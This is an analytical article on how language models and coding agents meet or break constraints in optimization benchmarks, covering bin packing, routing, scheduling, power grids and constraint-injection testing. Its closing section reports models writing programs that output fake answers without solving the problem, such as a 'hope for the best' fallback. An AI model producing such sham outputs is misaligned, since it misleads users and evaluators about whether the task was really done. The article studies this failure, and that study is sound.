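Results on bin packing suggest that the answer format affects how often models break constraints. In NLCO, an answer is a list of groups of items, so the bins need no names, and the instructions forbid renaming anything or inventing labels. Models gave feasible answers to 83 per cent of the large instances on average. In ConstraintBench, where the bins have names, o4-mini gave feasible answers to 1 of 20 tasks.

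Project scheduling shows a similar gap. NLCO's models, including the weak ones, gave feasible solutions to an average of 31 per cent of the large instances, while the six models in ConstraintBench averaged 8.3 per cent on project planning. This adds to the doubt about how ConstraintBench counts durations. But ConstraintBench also adds special rules to its scenarios, for example that opening one facility requires opening another, whereas NLCO mostly keeps to the textbook versions. Models that follow the textbook rules may still miss unusual ones, which could explain some of the gap.

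All the models tested in NLCO came out in 2025, and the newest in ConstraintBench came out in February 2026. Neither paper's figures should be used to judge what current models can do.

### When the constraints are equations

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, March 2026) tested direct answering on a power-grid problem. The model sets each generator's output and the voltage at each junction to minimize cost. The problem is continuous rather than combinatorial, but it separates simple limits from constraints that link many decisions.

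The models passed about 55 to 60 per cent of the individual checks. They kept nearly every generator and voltage within its limits, but almost never satisfied the equations that balance the power at each junction. QwQ-32B, for example, met every generator and voltage limit on the 14-junction grid but only 0.4 per cent of the balance equations. These equations make up about 40 per cent of the checks, so an infeasible answer that satisfies all the simple limits and none of the equations still scores about 60 per cent.

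Bernier and colleagues tested only fairly small models (8 to 32 billion parameters) and excluded unreadable answers from the scores. Training on solved examples made the output easier to read but barely changed the share of satisfied constraints. Rewarding satisfied constraints during training raised one model's success on the balance equations from 10.6 to 24.6 per cent on a 30-junction grid, but lowered it from 3.9 to 1.4 per cent on the 14-junction grid. Solving such equations normally takes repeated numerical calculation, so the failures are better evidence of trouble with arithmetic in text than of a failure to understand the rules.

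### The same problems with solver code

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, compared reasoning in text with writing code for the Gurobi solver. As the problems grew, accuracy with solver code stayed high or fell only slightly, while accuracy with reasoning in text was severely limited.

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison on the large NLCO instances, and every model found optimal solutions more often with Gurobi code than by answering directly. The share of optimal solutions rose from 60.9 to 83.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 53.0 to 80.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 53.1 to 56.5 for o4-mini.

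o4-mini's programs failed to return the optimum on 43.5 per cent of the instances, although only 7.5 per cent of its direct answers to the same instances were infeasible. Some of those programs may have crashed or run out of time, and others may have left out a constraint. o4-mini could therefore often write a valid solution to an instance for which it could not write a working solver program.

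## Why can meeting the constraints be harder than improving the objective?

Tso and colleagues called feasibility, not objective value, the main bottleneck in ConstraintBench. Only 54 per cent of the 1,200 answers met every constraint, but those that did came fairly close to the optimum on average. This contrast comes partly from how researchers score the two and partly from the problems themselves.

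### One broken constraint is enough

A solution is feasible only if it satisfies every constraint. Suppose there are 100 constraints and a model satisfies each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It would satisfy all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so it would return an invalid solution nearly two times out of three.

But constraints are rarely independent. The problem description may state the separation rule for 50 planes in one sentence, but the rule applies to 1,225 pairs of planes, so a model that misreads it may write a program that breaks many constraints at once. Suppose instead that the 100 constraints come from ten rules with ten constraints each, and that the model has a 0.01 probability of getting each rule wrong. If it gets a rule wrong, it breaks all ten of that rule's constraints.

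| | 100 independent constraints | 10 rules with 10 constraints each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given constraint holds | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance that all 100 hold | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Average violations per invalid solution | 1.6 | 10.5 |

The same share of broken constraints can therefore go with very different shares of invalid solutions. The number of violations per infeasible answer, in the bottom row, is a rough test of whether the errors are separate slips or one repeated mistake. In ConstraintBench, order fulfilment has a single violation per infeasible answer, which is consistent with separate slips, while project planning has nearly 13, which is consistent with one repeated mistake. Multiplying small error rates thus explains the invalid solutions fairly well in some domains but poorly in others.

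### Partial credit for cost

A solution usually gets partial credit for its objective value. A delivery plan 10 per cent longer than the best one scores 0.91 in CO-Bench. If constraints were scored the same way, the model in the example would score 0.99 on them.

Simple heuristics often earn most of the credit for cost, and some come with a guarantee. One example is a construction for the travelling salesman problem. If the distances are the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, it always gives a tour at most twice as long as the best one:

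1. Find the shortest set of roads that connects all the places, known as a minimum spanning tree. The best tour with one road removed also connects all the places, so the tree can't be longer than the best tour.
2. Walk around the tree, using each road once in each direction. The walk visits every place and is at most twice as long as the best tour.
3. Follow the walk, but skip places already visited and go straight to the next new one. By the triangle inequality, these shortcuts never add distance.

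In this example, the shop with four customers has one van big enough for all 18 parcels. The roads from the shop to A, A to B, A to C and C to D form a minimum spanning tree of 19 km, and the walk around it uses each road twice, for a total of 38 km. With shortcuts, the van visits A, B, C and D in that order and drives 31 km. The best tour is 29 km, so the van's route is 7 per cent longer, while the guarantee allows up to 100 per cent.

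The guarantee holds only because every order of the stops is valid. If customer C has a time window, the van may arrive too late even on the shortest route.

### Averages that leave out the failures

HeuriGym and ConstraintBench average quality over valid solutions only. If models fail mostly on hard instances, the average comes mostly from easy ones.

Suppose five of ten instances are easy and five are hard. One program solves only the easy ones, with a gap of 2 per cent. Another does equally well on those and also solves the hard ones, with a gap of 20 per cent. The second program is more useful, but its average gap over the instances it solves is 11 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the first.

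ConstraintBench shows a mild form of this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher average quality than GPT-5.2 (96.0 against 93.8 per cent), but it gave feasible routes for only 2 of the 20 vehicle routing tasks, compared with 16 for GPT-5.2. Feasible routes had a median gap of nearly 10 per cent. If all these routes had a gap of 10 per cent, excluding them would narrow the difference between the two models from 2.2 points to about 1.8, so the mix of domains explains only a little of the difference. The effect could be larger within a domain, but the published figures don't show how hard the failed tasks were.

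Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guard against this effect in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, which tests agents on large routing, scheduling and industrial problems. They report a program's average over all instances only if every run was valid. Otherwise, they compare programs on the instances that all of them solved in every run. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes any instance that at least one program failed to solve in any run.

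### When any valid solution is hard to find

In the plain travelling salesman problem, every order of the stops is feasible, as *Deep Policy Dynamic Programming for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2021) notes. Adding time windows can make it very hard to find even one valid tour. *Local search in routing problems with time windows* (Savelsbergh, 1985) proved that deciding whether a valid tour exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The problem remains NP-complete even if all the numbers in the instance are small.

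Savelsbergh's proof turns a number puzzle into a tour. For example, suppose the puzzle is to split the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, which add up to 40, into two groups of three that each add up to 20. Each number becomes a stop that takes that many minutes, and the salesman also has an appointment at exactly minute 20. He has to finish by minute 40, which leaves no time to spare, so the stops before the appointment must take exactly 20 minutes. Any valid tour therefore also solves the puzzle.

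The salesman can meet the constraints by making stops of 6, 6 and 8 minutes before the appointment and 6, 7 and 7 minutes after it. If he always takes the shortest remaining stop, he makes the three 6-minute stops first, waits two minutes for the appointment and finishes at minute 42. The general proof uses groups of three numbers, with an appointment between consecutive groups. A fast method that always found a valid tour would solve all such puzzles, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them.

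The example also shows why building a tour one stop at a time is risky. Every stop the salesman chose was on time when he chose it. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) also points out that a valid stop can cause a delay that makes other stops impossible to reach on time. Working out which next stops are safe is therefore also NP-hard.

Improving a tour also takes more work once it has time windows. A common method replaces two links of the tour with two others, which reverses the stretch between them. In the plain problem, a program only has to check whether the new links are shorter. With time windows, a change at one point may affect the whole route, as Savelsbergh explained in *Local search algorithms for constrained routing problems* (1990). A tour of 1,000 stops has about half a million such exchanges, and a simple check of each could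 involve up to 1,000 arrival times. The method in the 1985 paper avoids most of this work by trying the exchanges in a fixed order and tracking how much delay the reversed stretch can absorb, so each check takes only a few steps. An agent has to know or rediscover a method like this to search quickly without skipping the check.

Finding a valid solution is also hard in minor-embedding, which fits the graph of a problem onto the circuits of a quantum computer. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a valid fit exists is NP-complete, even with a full list of the pieces one may use. They also let models answer that no solution exists. GPT-5.2 was right on 96 per cent of the impossible instances but only 61 per cent of the possible ones, because it often answered that no solution existed when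 one did.

### The travelling thief

*The Traveling Thief Problem with Time Windows* (Angmalisang and Neumann, April 2026) shows how badly established heuristics can do once time windows are added to a problem. In the travelling thief problem, a thief visits every city once and chooses what to steal. Each item brings a profit but adds weight, which slows the thief down, and the thief pays rent on the knapsack for the length of the trip. With time windows, the thief may visit each city only during a set period.

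Angmalisang and Neumann adapted five existing methods, none of which uses a language model. S4, S5 and C5 are heuristics for the ordinary thief problem, while LKH-3 and VSR-LKH-3 are strong programs for tours with time windows. They ran each method 30 times in each of 16 settings, made up of four maps (51, 100, 150 and 225 cities) with four sets of time windows each. The last column gives the results after they supplied a better starting tour.

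| Method | Settings with any valid run, out of 16 | With the new starting tour |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 2 | 14 |
| S5 | 0 | 14 |
| C5 | 0 | 14 |
| LKH-3 | 12 | not tested |
| VSR-LKH-3 | 2 | not tested |

In 64 of the 80 combinations of method and setting, none of the 30 runs found a valid solution. S5, which is among the best methods for the ordinary problem, starts by looking for a short tour, but a short tour may not reach every city on time. Even the direction matters, because reversing a tour changes its arrival times but not its length.

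A simple rule builds the new starting tour by scoring each unvisited city on travel time and on whether the thief would arrive early, on time or late. It gives priority to cities where the thief is already running late. With this start, S4, S5 and C5 produced valid solutions in every run in 14 of the 16 settings. In the other two, the starting tour was invalid and none of the three could repair it.

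Once S5 had a starting rule that took time into account, increasing profit became harder for it than meeting the constraints. S5 returned the same result in all 30 runs of each setting, because its search for short tours never found a valid improvement on the starting tour. In one setting with 51 cities, its profit was 309, compared with an average of 3,835 for Angmalisang and Neumann's own method.

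NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and many practical ones are much easier. With an unlimited fleet, for example, a planner could send a separate van to every customer. That plan is expensive, but it is valid if each van can reach its customer from the depot in time.

### Scores of zero and penalty terms

CO-Bench scores every invalid solution 0, so the score does little to guide a search toward a valid one. In the three-plane example, landing at minutes 0, 3 and 7 is a minute closer to meeting the separation requirement than landing at 0, 3 and 6, but both schedules score 0.

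Many heuristics use a finite penalty instead. They minimise

f(x) + λ · v(x)

where f(x) is the cost, v(x) is the total number of minutes by which the schedule breaks its constraints, and λ is the penalty per minute. The table compares the schedules from the example at two penalty rates.

| A, B, C land at | Cost | Minutes of violation | Total if λ = 6 | Total if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
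| 0, 3, 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 0, 3, 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 9, 3, 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With a penalty of λ = 6 per minute of violation, the schedule with the lowest total is invalid. It has an objective value of 1 and falls 1 minute short of a required separation, so its total is 1 + λ = 7. The valid schedule has an objective value of 9 and no penalty, so it has the lower total only if λ is greater than 8.

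The right penalty rate λ depends on the instance. If each minute off target added 10 to the objective instead of 1, λ would have to exceed 80. An extremely high λ prevents an invalid schedule from scoring best, but the search will then rarely pass through an invalid schedule to reach a better valid one.

Some methods avoid choosing a fixed rate. Wang, Chen and colleagues repair invalid answers with Feasibility Jump, which changes one variable at a time to reduce the weighted violations. When it gets stuck, it raises the weights of the constraints that are still broken. Angmalisang and Neumann compare violations first and use the objective only to break ties. They rejected penalties because a long trip can make the thief's profit extremely negative even in a valid solution, so a fixed rate might not balance profit against violations. Under their rule, the schedule 0, 3 and 7 beats 0, 3 and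 6, and any valid schedule beats both.

A graded penalty can still mislead, because it rewards moving plane C from minute 6 to minute 7 but doesn't show that the planes have to land in a different order.

It is hard to tell how much of the agents' trouble with constraints comes from scoring invalid solutions as 0. CO-Bench averages the scores over the development instances, so the average still rises when a revision produces valid solutions for more of them. An agent can also write its program to penalize constraint violations, whatever score it receives. The score is least helpful when a program fails on every instance, because every revision then gets 0 until one produces a valid solution.

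### Changes that raise quality and lower validity

Some ways of searching for better solutions also make invalid ones more likely. One is raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 the model always chooses the most likely word, and at higher temperatures the programs it writes vary more.

*HeuriGym* reports yield (the share of instances solved validly) and quality for eight models at three temperatures.

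| Model | Yield at 0 | Yield at 0.5 | Yield at 1 | Quality at 0 | Quality at 0.5 | Quality at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
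| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Between temperatures 0 and 1, yield fell for seven of the eight models and quality rose for five. The trade-off was clearest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose yield fell from 0.66 to 0.48 while its quality rose from 0.53 to 0.77. But Qwen3-235B improved on both measures and Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on both.

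*HeuriGym* calls this a fundamental trade-off and illustrates it with three models, but its full results support a weaker claim. Only four of the eight models lost yield and gained quality, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Llama models did better on both measures at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0. The paper also doesn't estimate how much the results would vary between runs. Some of the gain in quality could again be the selection effect, since a model that stops solving the instances it had solved badly will have a higher average on the rest.

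Asking for speed can have a similar effect. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for a correct program with one that also asked for an efficient search. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code for OR-Tools, the efficiency prompt cut its share of correctly solved instances from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent. DeepSeek returned slightly more solutions with that prompt, but the checker accepted 68 per cent of them instead of 84. The other two models' results barely changed, with GPT-5.3-Codex going from 70.2 to 71.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.6 to 72.2.

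Wang and colleagues traced many of the losses to shortcuts in the code. Some programs replaced a complete search with an approximate one, and others gave the solver unverified limits. A wrong limit can rule out the best solution or every solution. The median gain in speed was only 3 to 12 per cent. These results don't measure validity alone, because a correct answer also had to be optimal for the 42 of the 100 problems that have an objective.

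### When cost is the harder part

In several results, meeting the constraints was easier than optimizing the objective. In ConstraintBench's facility location tasks, for example, 85 per cent of the plans were feasible but none was within 0.1 per cent of the optimum, although the reference values may be slightly too low. The same plans look better when judged by their median gap of 9.4 per cent, which means that the typical plan reached about 91 per cent of the optimum.

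Newer agents have little trouble with validity when the rules are simple. Lv and colleagues had four agents, one of them running GPT-6-Astra, improve existing solvers for the travelling salesman problem and for flow-shop scheduling, in which every job visits the same machines in the same order. On new instances with up to 47,608 cities or 800 jobs, every run of each agent's final program produced a valid solution. Any order of cities or jobs is valid in these problems, so the programs differed only in objective value.

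Complicated rules need not cause failures either, if the agent starts from good code. Lv and colleagues also gave three of the agents a solver for cutting glass sheets, based on a contest winner's. A valid plan has to avoid defects in the glass, cut each piece from edge to edge and keep the items in order. In tests on the development instances, all 45 runs of each agent's program produced valid plans, as did all 45 runs of the original solver. The original code already met the constraints, so the agents only had to avoid breaking it. When the agents wrote solvers from scratch, their programs beat the human-designed ones on flow-shop scheduling but fell far behind on the travelling salesman problem and on glass cutting.

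Agents can also be very good at improving the objective. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), agents found better schedules than the best published ones on three families of scheduling problems. A valid schedule is easy to find in a standard job shop without deadlines, because running the jobs one after another always works.

Whether meeting the constraints is harder than improving the objective also depends on how close to the optimum a solution has to be. The table uses Tso and colleagues' figures to show the share of all answers that were feasible, and the share of those feasible answers that came within each distance of the optimum. Crew assignment has no row of its own because it had only one feasible answer.

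| Domain | Feasible, % | Within 0.1%, % of feasible | Within 1%, % of feasible | Within 5%, % of feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Production mix | 83 | 68 | 87 | 96 |
| Order fulfilment | 79 | 14 | 46 | 68 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 77 | 45 | 45 | 70 |
| Shift scheduling | 71 | 60 | 73 | 94 |
| Portfolio | 67 | 15 | 42 | 95 |
| Vehicle routing | 42 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
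| Bin packing | 27 | 53 | 53 | 62 |
| Project planning | 8 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| All ten domains | 54 | 32 | 45 | 71 |

Whether the constraints or the objective is harder depends on how close to the optimum a plan must be. Overall, 54 per cent of answers met the constraints, and 71 per cent of those were within 5 per cent of the optimum, so meeting the constraints is the harder step at that tolerance. Only 45 per cent of the answers that met the constraints were within 1 per cent of the optimum, so the objective is harder if a plan has to be that close. At 0.1 per cent, meeting the constraints is the harder step only in bin packing and project planning.

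Counting eliminated answers makes the constraints look harder to meet than the cost thresholds. The constraints eliminated 553 of the 1,200 answers, while even the strictest cost threshold eliminated only 442 more. But every answer is tested against the constraints, and only the 647 feasible ones are tested on cost. Tso and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds if it means that the constraints eliminate the most answers, but not if it means that feasible answers are usually close to optimal, unless a gap of several per cent counts as close.

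## Does a broken constraint show that the agent misunderstood the problem?

An invalid solution doesn't by itself establish the conclusion Sun and colleagues draw from CO-Bench, that agents struggle to understand constraints. If an agent's program returns a plan that puts 11 parcels in a van with room for 10, the agent may have misread the capacity rule, but at least five other causes could produce the same plan.

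| Cause | What would single it out |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the rule | It makes the same mistake in everything it writes, including a plain statement of the rule |
| The agent understood the rule but coded it wrongly | It states the rule correctly, but the code has a slip, such as a load that it doesn't update after a swap |
| The program found no feasible solution in time | The program's own check rejects the plan, and a longer run gives a valid one |
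| The description was ambiguous | Several models make the same choice, and one more sentence in the description changes it |
| The checker is wrong | It rejects a plan that people have verified by hand |
| The feedback never tested the rule | The violations stop once the feedback covers the rule, with the description unchanged |

Sorting failures by type, as *HeuriGym* does, can't distinguish a misread rule from a coding mistake. The checker may also be at fault, as the disputed durations in ConstraintBench show. Better evidence comes from changing one thing about a task and checking whether the failures change too.

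### The same problem in other words

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) tested whether models solve a problem equally well when only its presentation changes. Its dataset, Everyday Hard Optimization Problems (EHOP), uses three NP-hard problems. In graph colouring, the task is to colour every point in a network with as few colours as possible, so that no two connected points have the same colour. In the knapsack problem, it is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The third is the travelling salesman problem.

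The main comparison used 150 random instances of each problem, with 4 to 9 points or cities, or 4 to 24 items. Each instance appeared in eight versions. The textbook version uses the standard terms, and three "costumed" versions tell a story with the same numbers. In one story, a teacher divides students into groups without putting friends together. The other four versions invert the task. Inverted graph colouring, for example, forbids two *unconnected* points from sharing a colour.

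The inverted instances are exactly as hard as the originals. If the textbook version connects points 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, the inverted one connects the other three pairs, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Giving points 1 and 2 one colour and points 3 and 4 another solves both.

The table gives the percentage of instances that each of two of the four models solved optimally. The costumed column averages the results for the three stories, and the inverted column gives the results for the inverted textbook version.

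| Problem | Model and method | Textbook | Costumed | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o, in text | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| | GPT-4o, solver code | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, in text | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, solver code | 91.3 | 97.1 | 51.3 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o, in text | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| | GPT-4o, solver code | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, in text | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
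| | DeepSeek-R1, solver code | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o, in text | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| | GPT-4o, solver code | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, in text | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, solver code | 82.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 |

Graph colouring is the cleanest test of a constraint, because inverting the problem changes the rule but not the objective. It also has the largest drops, with GPT-4o falling from 60 per cent to almost zero and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 100 to 38 per cent. On graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem, GPT-4o's solver code did much worse on the story versions than on the textbook versions. Gurobi does the search when that code runs, so the extra failures must come from translating the problem into code.

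These figures count valid but suboptimal answers as failures, so they are not violation rates. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's failures on the inverted versions have a deeper cause than misreading a single word. They checked how many of its failed answers would have been optimal for the textbook version, which would suggest that the model had overlooked the changed word. The share was 10 per cent when the model reasoned in text after seeing a worked example, and 16 per cent when it wrote solver code.

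Their test misses some misreadings because GPT-4o often fails on the textbook version too. It solved an average of 49 per cent of textbook instances in text and 77 per cent with solver code. If its success rate is the same when it attempts the textbook problem by mistake, such mistakes explain about 20 per cent of the failures in text (10/0.49) and 21 per cent of those with code (16/0.77). This rough estimate supports their conclusion, since about four fifths of the failures still need another explanation.

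DeepSeek-R1 often fails for reasons other than misreading a rule. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its failed attempts in text and found that 93 had reached the token limit before the model settled on an answer. Of 100 failed attempts with solver code, 41 broke the format by adding explanations or more code after the answer, 32 had Python errors and 20 had copied the data wrongly, for instance by omitting a connection in the graph.

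### Formulating a problem and computing its answer

In OPT-Engine, Chen and colleagues separate the two steps by giving a model the same problems with different tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned in text, reasoned with Python but no solver, or wrote code for Gurobi. The table gives the percentage of answers that were feasible and the percentage with an objective value within 0.1 per cent of the correct one.

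| Problem | Method | Feasible, easy | Right value, easy | Feasible, hard | Right value, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Text | 73.3 | 58.3 | 64.0 | 2.0 |
| | Text and Python | 86.7 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| | Solver code | 98.3 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Knapsack | Text | 93.9 | 89.2 | 61.8 | 45.6 |
| | Text and Python | 98.5 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| | Solver code | 100.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 95.7 |
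| Network flow | Text | 40.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Text and Python | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| | Solver code | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In the network flow problem, a company ships goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost. It has to use each warehouse's supply, meet each shop's demand and respect a limit on every route. On the hard instances, none of DeepSeek-V3.2's text answers was feasible, but its solver code found the optimum every time. Code that left out any of these constraints would be very unlikely to do that. The model could therefore formulate the constraints that its text answers broke, so those violations are poor evidence that it misunderstood the problem.

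The travelling salesman results are also odd because 36 per cent of the text answers to hard instances failed, even though any order of the cities is a valid tour and a feasible answer only has to list each city once. The prompt asked for the objective value in a marked field and for the decision variables, but it set no format for the variables, so some of these failures may be incomplete descriptions of a tour.

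A model could also write correct solver code by recalling a textbook formulation. To find out what disturbs the code, Chen and colleagues changed the problems in three ways:

- **Wording.** They described the same instance in three styles, from a delivery service looking for a short route to a "shortest Hamiltonian tour". Accuracy stayed stable.
- **Objective.** They added a constant, such as a detour of 10 km that every route must include. This had a negligible effect.
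- **Constraints.** They added one or two simple rules, and accuracy dropped substantially both in text and with solver code.

In the knapsack problem, the new rules were that the hiker must take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and that taking item 3 reduces the capacity by 2 kg. With x_i equal to 1 if the hiker takes item i, w_i its weight and C the capacity, they become

x_1 + x_2 = 1

sum of w_i · x_i over all items ≤ C − 2 · x_3.

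Neither rule adds a variable or makes the problem much harder for a solver. In the failed attempts, the solver code had errors such as omitted constraints. Chen and colleagues conclude that once a solver does the computing, the main bottleneck is formulating the constraints. When the model works out the answer in text, computing is also a bottleneck. The researchers suggest that models rely on familiar textbook versions of problems, which would explain why a small change to one causes so much trouble.

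The comparison favours objectives over constraints, because adding 10 km to every route leaves the best route unchanged, while a new rule can change it. A more serious change to the objective can evidently cause failures too. In tests by Duchnowski and colleagues, the score for GPT-4o's solver code fell from 86.0 to 75.3 per cent when the travelling salesman problem was inverted so that the model had to look for the longest tour.

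OPT-Engine and EHOP changed the wording of problems in different ways, which may explain why they seem to disagree about its effect. In all three OPT-Engine styles, the task is explicitly to find a short route through some cities. In one EHOP story, the task is to find a seating plan that minimises political tension at a round table, which is the same underlying problem. The models also differ in age, as DeepSeek-V3.2 is more than a year newer than GPT-4o.

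### Testing one constraint at a time

A program can return the right objective value even if it leaves out a rule. In the three-plane example, if C has a target of 8 and a window ending at 10, the best schedule is 0, 3 and 8 with or without the 8-minute separation between A and C. The rule does not bind, meaning that removing it doesn't change the best value.

Testing the program on the schedule 0, 3 and 7 reveals the omission. This schedule puts A and C a minute too close together but breaks no other rule, so a correct program rejects it and the faulty one accepts it. The faulty program would never return this schedule, because the schedule's objective value is 1 and the minimum is 0, so a test of the objective value can't expose the error.

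Luo and colleagues turned this idea into a method for vehicle routing, which they call constraint injection. It works as follows:

1. An expert-written program serves as the reference, and a simple heuristic builds a feasible set of routes.
2. An automatic edit breaks one kind of rule. For capacity, it moves a customer to another van. In one example, this changes the loads of two vans from 14.5 and 16.1 to 18.0 and 12.6.
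3. If the vans have room to spare, the method lowers their capacity until only the edited routes break the rule. In the example, the new capacity is 14.5 + 0.85 × (18.0 − 14.5), or about 17.48.
4. The reference program has to accept the original routes and reject the edited ones. Otherwise the method discards the case.
5. The method takes the program under test, replaces its objective with a constant and fixes the links between customers to match the proposed routes. The solver now only has to decide whether the program's constraints allow them.
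6. The program passes if it accepts the original routes and rejects every edited version. Accepting an edited version means that a rule is missing, and rejecting the original means that the program has added a false one.

Other edits remove a customer, cut a loop of customers off from the depot or put a drop-off before its pickup. Each edited solution breaks only one kind of rule. If it broke two, a program that enforced only one of them would still reject it, and nobody would notice that the other was missing. If the vans are identical, step 5 also has to keep each route's customers together, or the solver could fix an overload by moving some of them to another van.

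Luo and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to write solver programs from descriptions. Of the 7,347 programs that returned the right objective value, 550 (7.5 per cent) failed the injection test. Of those, 450 were missing a rule and 100 had a false one.

| Rule | Missing | False or too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Serving every customer, with no loops cut off from the depot | 268 | 0 |
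| Time windows | 56 | 21 |
| Deliveries before collections | 44 | 0 |
| Van capacity | 30 | 38 |
| Route length | 24 | 40 |
| Capacity of each compartment | 21 | 1 |
| Pickup before drop-off | 5 | 0 |
| Same van for a pickup and its drop-off | 2 | 0 |

The counts don't rank the rules by difficulty, because nearly every kind of routing problem has the rule in the first row, while only some have time windows or compartments.

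A missing rule also doesn't always show that a model misread the text. The same models had written the descriptions by working backwards from the reference code. Technical wording was deliberately left out of some shortened versions, including the ban on loops that never reach the depot. A person would take that ban for granted, but a program still has to include it. Some of the 268 omissions may therefore come from gaps in the descriptions.

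Luo and colleagues also used the test to train a small model with 8 billion parameters. The trained model solved 93.0 per cent of 700 routing problems, against 89.0 per cent for a version trained without injection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.7 per cent. All these scores are based only on the objective value, so they may count programs with missing rules as correct, which is the weakness the paper identifies. The test can also miss errors that appear only when several rules interact, and it doesn't cover every rule about how routes start and end at the depot.

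### Reading the faulty programs

Another way to separate the causes is to read the code. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang and colleagues looked at solutions that OR-Tools programs had produced and the reference model had rejected as infeasible. There were 837 such solutions across three models, and the audit covered the twelve problems that accounted for 750 of them.

| Main cause | Share, % | Example |
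|---|---|---|
| The code omits one or two stated rules | 38 | Some rules of a travelling salesman problem with time windows are missing |
| The description doesn't settle how to write the answer | 36 | In a kidney exchange, it is unclear how to mark a pair without a match |
| The model applies the wrong textbook problem | 16 | A buyer who may skip cities has to visit all of them |
| The model misreads a marker in the data | 10 | A fuel cost of 0 means a free move, but the code treats it as no road |

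In the kidney exchange problem, all three models marked an unmatched pair by pointing it to itself. The checker rejected this, which produced 108 failures, although the exchanges themselves may have been valid. Because the three models independently chose the same convention, the problem description is more likely at fault than the models. The descriptions also rarely explained the markers in the data, so up to 46 per cent of the audited failures could come from something they left unspecified.

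The other 54 per cent are better evidence of misunderstanding, since the code contradicts or ignores something in the text. But an audit of the code can only show that a rule is missing, and a model that drops two rules out of nine might still list all nine if asked. The percentages are also approximate, because Wang and colleagues generally assigned one main cause to each problem, not to each program.

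The same models also wrote plain Python programs for these problems, without a solver. If a model fails on a problem both with and without the solver, it probably translated the rules wrongly. If only the plain program fails, the more likely cause is a fault in the search code the model had to write itself.

| Model | Wrong answers from plain Python | Translation, % | Search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
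| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 739 | 49 | 51 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 377 | 37 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 262 | 71 | 29 |

About 170 of these 1,378 wrong answers were feasible but not optimal, so they broke no constraint. If all 170 belong to the search group, translation errors account for roughly 57 per cent of the invalid answers.

The split is only an estimate, because a program can contain both kinds of error. The paper is also inconsistent about one problem, PerfectSquare, in which a program has to fit small squares into a large one. Its audit of the solver code lists 40 failures by DeepSeek-V3.2 on this problem, but its audit of the plain programs lists PerfectSquare as a problem on which programs fail only without a solver. Moving DeepSeek's 60 failures on PerfectSquare to the translation group would raise that group's share for the model from 49 to 57 per cent.

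### Answers that only look like solutions

Some of the plain programs returned a made-up answer without solving the problem. For PerfectSquare, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that puts every small square in the same corner, without searching, if there are more than 34 of them or the large square is wider than 90. On smaller instances it searches up to a fixed number of steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar program for a chess problem that asks for a closed path of knight's moves. If 20 random starts fail, the code under the comment "hope for the best" lists the squares row by row.

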